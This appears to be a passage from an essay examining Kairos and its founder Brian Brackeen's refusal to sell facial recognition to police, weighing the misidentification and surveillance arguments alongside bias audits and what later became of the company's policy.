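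Muthukumar and colleagues tried to find out which features affected the classifiers' results. They digitally lightened the skin in portraits of 212 darker-skinned women and ran IBM's classifier again. Depending on the method, only five or nine of the women were labelled correctly after lightening but not before. Hair seemed a likelier explanation, because 29 of the 33 women they counted as mislabelled had short hair, but the gap remained when they cropped out the hair and used other classifiers. They concluded that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered, and that the software associated make-up with women.

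The researchers worked for IBM and studied an IBM product on a few hundred faces, so there is reason for some caution about the result. If it's right, more varied data could still help, but a company that balanced its photographs by skin tone alone might miss the problem. It would also need photographs of women with short hair and no make-up, and a wide range of face shapes.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of nearly a million annotated Flickr photographs intended to reduce bias. The photographers had posted them under licences that allowed reuse, but neither they nor the people pictured had expressly agreed to this use, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019). Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported IBM's reply that the project was research meant to make face recognition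 more accurate. A photographer later led a class action against the company, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on the website Exposing.ai.

Collecting a balanced set of photographs places a heavier burden on groups that are rare in the available pictures, because the set has to include a larger share of their photographs. Raji and colleagues ran into this with CelebSET, where a picture of a Black celebrity in the source collection was twice as likely to end up in the test as a picture of a white one. They also describe a startup's deal with the government of Zimbabwe to gather the faces of millions of citizens without seeking their active consent.

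## Brian Brackeen's response and the refusal to sell to police

Like the companies named in *Gender Shades*, Brackeen thought that more varied photographs would fix the bias. But Kairos had avoided government work since before that study, and by mid-2018 Brackeen was giving two reasons for refusing to sell to police, only one of which better data could remove.

### What Brackeen said, 2016 to June 2018

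In October 2016 researchers at Georgetown University reported that 117 million American adults, about one in two, were in face recognition databases with few rules on access. Brackeen responded on Kairos's blog that the company had no government ties and planned none. He backed Georgetown's proposals for regular accuracy tests and for state and federal laws, and agreed that nobody should use the technology to target specific groups. (He also wrote that most of the 117 million were African American, which can't be right for half the country's adults.)

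At that point Brackeen didn't oppose police use in principle. He quoted Sakira Cook, a civil rights lawyer, who blamed bias in how and where police deployed the software rather than the software itself. He also wrote that one could assume the FBI's tools served to protect the country.

When the *Gender Shades* results became public in February 2018, Brackeen accepted them in a second post for Kairos. He compared an algorithm to a child, who can't be expected to recognise something they have seldom seen, and predicted that more pictures of darker-skinned women and people of mixed ancestry "will close the gap". He proposed a "bias standard" that would require companies to train and test their software on globally representative data, and invited Buolamwini's team to help establish it. He gave no error rates for Kairos's software, whereas IBM supplied test results for the new version of its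 software that same month.

In the same post, Brackeen attacked the *New York Times* headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy" as "counter productive, sensational, and dangerous" because it would make people distrust the technology. The headline was roughly accurate about the gender results, but it confused gender classification with face recognition, a mistake Brackeen also made in his own summary.

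His tone hardened in May, after news that Amazon was supplying Rekognition to police. In The Next Web's *Facial recognition company CEO explains why government surveillance is bad for privacy* (2018), he called for an end to facial recognition surveillance and said Kairos would not "chase profits at the cost of human rights".

In June, Axon, formerly Taser, which makes body cameras for police, asked Kairos about a partnership on face recognition, and Brackeen declined. Kairos did not supply governments or their contractors, and it had also turned down a request to put its software in drones, according to Biometric Update's *Kairos refuses contract to provide Axon with facial recognition system*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal.

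A few days later Brackeen published an opinion article on the news site TechCrunch. He called police use of commercial face recognition "irresponsible and dangerous" and wrote that any company that willingly gave the software to a government was endangering lives, according to Gizmodo's *Face Recognition CEO Says Use of This Tech by Police Is 'Irresponsible and Dangerous'*. Brackeen also said that several police departments and the CIA's venture capital arm had approached Kairos and that it had turned them all down, according to Axios' *CEO of facial-recognition company calls police use "irresponsible"*.

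### The argument from misidentification

Brackeen argued that existing software was trained on too few images of people of colour to identify them reliably. Police who relied on it would therefore suspect the wrong people, who would more often be Black. Gizmodo quotes him as saying this "could lead to wrongful conviction, or far worse".

There was less evidence for the first step in 2018 than there is now. Lever (2018), in *As facial recognition use grows, so do privacy fears*, reported that the Georgetown researchers had found algorithms five to 10 percent less accurate on African Americans than on white people. NIST's large tests of false matches came the following year, and the documented wrongful arrests have since confirmed the rest of the argument.

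Brackeen also told The Next Web that even a tiny increase in false matches, at scale, could mean hundreds of thousands or millions of misidentified people. The number depends on how many searches police run. If the false match rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point, it would take 100 million searches to misidentify another 100,000 people. Detectives who look up one suspect at a time would need a long time to run that many. Live cameras run a search on every passer-by, so 200 cameras that each scanned 1,000 faces a day would reach 100 million searches in 500 days.

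If the errors disappeared, this argument would give Kairos no reason to keep refusing. It supports postponing sales to police, and a company that relied on it alone ought to say what test result would end the wait. The test conditions would also have to resemble those of police work. The Federation of American Scientists points out that modern systems can be highly accurate when a person looks into a phone or passport camera, but that accuracy is much lower and harder to measure on surveillance images.

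### The argument from surveillance

Brackeen's second argument would hold even if the software made no errors. In a passage of the TechCrunch article that Lever quotes, he called government surveillance with face recognition "an extraordinary invasion of the privacy of all citizens". He had told The Next Web that Rekognition could let the authorities flag people at sporting events, political rallies and protests.

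Accuracy makes face recognition more harmful when police use it to monitor protests. With software that never made a mistake, police could record everyone who attended, and nobody in the record could claim to have been somewhere else. A statement on the website of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls face recognition in policing "always dangerous—no matter its accuracy" and cites the FBI's past surveillance of political dissent.

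Police in New Orleans have since used face recognition in roughly the way Brackeen feared. They ran it on live camera feeds to make immediate arrests, the first known widespread effort of this kind in a major US city, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in FlowingData's *Undisclosed surveillance with facial recognition in New Orleans* (2025). The system had operated for two years before the newspaper's inquiry.

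Brackeen's two arguments conflict over the remedy. Photographs that help software tell Black faces apart also help it track Black people. In June 2018 he told Axios that Kairos was compiling a labelled database of varied faces, which it would release free the next year for anyone to train on. That would have included Amazon and other companies that sold to police. The release would be a public service under his first argument, but under his second it would improve a tool that he thought the police shouldn't have.

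The refusal also ruled out police uses that the surveillance argument doesn't cover. After a gunman attacked a newsroom in Annapolis, Maryland, in June 2018, the arrested suspect would not cooperate, and police couldn't immediately identify him from fingerprints. They identified him with face recognition, and the county's police chief, Timothy Altomare, told Lever that it would otherwise have taken much longer. The man was already in custody, so the search didn't require scanning a crowd. Amazon made a similar case for Rekognition, saying it could help find abducted children and fight human trafficking.

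Someone who accepts the surveillance argument could still allow searches like the one in Annapolis while banning live scanning. Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested instead limiting the databases to people who are in prison or wanted for a violent crime. The philosopher Evan Selinger thought such rules would fail because procedures could not restrain a technology so useful for oppression. Kairos's blanket refusal fits Selinger's view better than Feeney's. It is also much easier for a small supplier to keep, since Kairos had no way to supervise how a police department used its software.

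### Whether refusing leaves police with worse software

Axios objected that, by withdrawing, Kairos guaranteed that police would not get its "potentially less-biased platform", and that whoever won the contract might care less about equality.

Nobody had published a test of Kairos on a balanced set of faces when Axios wrote that. Two months later Raji and Buolamwini ran one, and Kairos did better than Amazon but worse than Microsoft, IBM and Face++. A police department would therefore have got a less biased gender classifier by choosing Kairos over Amazon, but not by choosing it over Microsoft. However, police mostly want to identify people, which the audit didn't test. The audit also left out some suppliers, such as the German company Cognitec and the Japanese company NEC, whose technology Maryland used. The objection holds only if Kairos was better at recognition than the companies police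 would otherwise turn to, and there is no evidence that it was.

The other half of the objection, that police would buy elsewhere, is well supported. Axios' *Reports detail spread of secretive facial recognition in the U.S.* (2019) described police departments across the country quietly adopting the technology, with advanced systems in Chicago and Detroit. One small company in Miami could hardly have prevented this by refusing to sell to police.

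Brackeen seems to have understood this, since he asked for "movement from the top of every single company" in the industry and had called for regulation since 2016. If every supplier refused, or a law required them all to, it would no longer matter whose software was least biased. A company also shares responsibility for harm it knowingly helps to cause, which gave him a reason to refuse even if refusing changed nothing. That reason is enough to justify Kairos's decision, but the refusal doesn't protect anyone from the software police buy instead.

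### The token sale

Kairos was selling digital tokens to investors when the article appeared, and Axios remarked that this was not a bad time to attract attention. Brackeen said the timing had nothing to do with the fundraising.

His position on government work was at least 20 months old by then, so he can't have invented it for the sale. The timing is harder to judge, though Axon's request and the row over Amazon are enough to explain it. The publicity doesn't appear to have brought in much money either. Kairos had signalled it would raise $30 million and got about $6 million, mostly from one investor, according to the Miami Herald's *After CEO shakeup, Miami tech company seeks new image* (2019).

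Kairos used the refusal in its marketing. In *YOUR QUESTIONS ANSWERED*, a help page for customers, the company answers a question about how it compares with competitors partly by pointing out that it is outspoken about misuse by police and governments. A policy can be both sincere and good advertising, and the advertising gave Kairos a reason to keep this one after Brackeen left.

### What became of the refusal

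Kairos removed Brackeen in autumn 2018 and sued him. He countersued, alleging among other things that the chairman, Steve O'Hara, had pressed him to drop his opposition to selling to police. Both sides dropped all claims in 2019 under a settlement reported by Biometric Update, so no court ruled on the allegation.

O'Hara's answer is more useful evidence of where the policy was heading. He said he knew of no attempt to sell to law enforcement and that the company did not plan to try before resolving issues of bias and privacy, according to Biometric Update's *Kairos founder alleges pressure to sell facial recognition to law enforcement*. He was describing a delay, whereas Brackeen had written that companies should stop such sales.

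Under Melissa Doval, who succeeded Brackeen, Kairos still had no police clients in February 2019. The company gave only the misidentification argument, saying that most databases held too few Black and brown faces to ensure accuracy, according to the Miami Herald. By 2021, Biometric Update's *Kairos developing 'Bias API' to address unequal biometrics performance* described the commitment not to sell to police as lasting until Kairos had fully addressed bias.

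Kairos now advertises "unbiased algorithms", so by its own account it has met that condition. It hasn't announced any police sales. On the help page, which was still online in August 2026, Kairos answers "No" when asked whether it sells to government or law enforcement "for surveillance programs". That qualifier makes the answer narrower than the 2018 policy, which excluded governments and their contractors altogether. Read literally, the answer would still be true if Kairos sold a police force software for checking the identities of suspects in custody.

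It's also unclear how Kairos would enforce the policy. Developers can now sign up without speaking to anyone, and larger customers can license the software to run on their own servers.

### No reply to the audit

Kairos and Brackeen had good reason to comment on the audit when it came out in January 2019, since it measured the fault they had warned about. Neither replied to it in their main public statements over the following years.

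The Miami Herald's February interview presented the audit as good news for Kairos. The newspaper reported that Kairos had a lower error rate than Amazon for darker-skinned women, and quoted an industry editor who thought MIT's research had shown Kairos to be at least competitive with the technology giants. It did not mention that Kairos's error rate for these women was 22.5%, or that three companies had done better. Doval said that Kairos would submit its products to NIST for voluntary testing.

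In March 2019, Doval conceded in *Is criticism against face recognition justified?* that the industry had a well-documented problem with misidentifying people with darker skin. She discussed Amazon's sales to police and Microsoft's ethical principles at some length but gave no results for Kairos.

The closest thing to an answer came from Stephen Moore, the chief scientist, who described in *AI Frontiers* a complete rebuild of the company's algorithms. (Kairos's website dates the post to October 2023, but Moore calls Doval the interim chief executive and says he joined "earlier this year", which places it in late 2018, before the audit appeared.) Kairos was collecting faces from around the world and using them to generate artificial ones, so that 10,000 real images could yield 500,000 new ones. Moore expected this to add variety. The generator can vary the lighting and camera angle, but it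 learns faces from the real images, so it may well produce poor images of any group that is rare among them. Moore promised to publish results in his next article.

### Kairos since 2019

In 2019 Kairos expanded further into retail and hotels, with a camera that gave retailers information about their customers. Brackeen returned in March 2021 to chair its scientific advisory board. In Kairos' *Algorithm bias*, he announced a "Bias API" that other companies could use to detect and fix bias in their own algorithms, and said he hoped to sell it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. He told Refresh Miami, a local technology news site, that Kairos then had about nine people, mostly in Singapore.

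The Bias API seems to have come to nothing. Kairos made no further public announcements until 2024, when it launched an identity verification service, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric liveness detection platform launched by Kairos*. A product summary that Kairos had online in July 2026 doesn't list a Bias API.

Kairos's website strongly suggests that the company still exists, though business directories disagree on whether it does. The site lists Miami as the company's headquarters and offers services to financial companies, gaming and dating sites, hotels, scooter firms, pornography sites, and shops that deliver alcohol or cannabis. In the main service, a customer's user uploads an identity document and a selfie. The software reads the document, checks that the selfie shows a live person, and compares the two faces. In March 2026 Kairos charged 30 cents for each check after the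 first 100, and less for larger volumes.

Most of this is one-to-one face recognition, and the user knows about it, which removes much of the surveillance problem. Errors still matter. Kairos' *From Blanket ID Checks to Smart Age Assurance* (2025) advises pornography sites in the UK to estimate each visitor's age from a selfie and to ask for a document only if the visitor might be under 18. Raji and colleagues found large gaps between groups in Microsoft's and Amazon's age estimates. If the software cleared 90% of adults in one group and 70% in another, adults in the second group would have to show identity documents three times as often.

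Kairos tells its customers to monitor the system for bias, but its product summary contains no error rates by group. The accuracy figure on its help page is 99.63%, measured on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photos of mostly white and male celebrities.

### Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Axon

Two years after Brackeen's article, larger companies also restricted face recognition. In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. The Appeal (2020), a criminal justice news site, attributed such pauses to pressure from critics. There is no sign that Kairos influenced the other companies.

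Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced a bill for a federal moratorium that month, but Congress did not pass it. The companies' policies were therefore voluntary, and each company could change its own. It is unclear whether all three policies still apply in 2026 as first announced.

Axon, the company Kairos turned down, has been slow to adopt face recognition. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras in December 2025, more than seven years after Kairos's refusal, so in this case no other supplier quickly took Kairos's place. Tim Cushing overlooked that trial when he wrote on Techdirt's *body cameras* page in July 2026 that Axon still hadn't made a foray into face recognition. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, presented it as a way for officers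 to capture a licence or document without looking down at a notepad.
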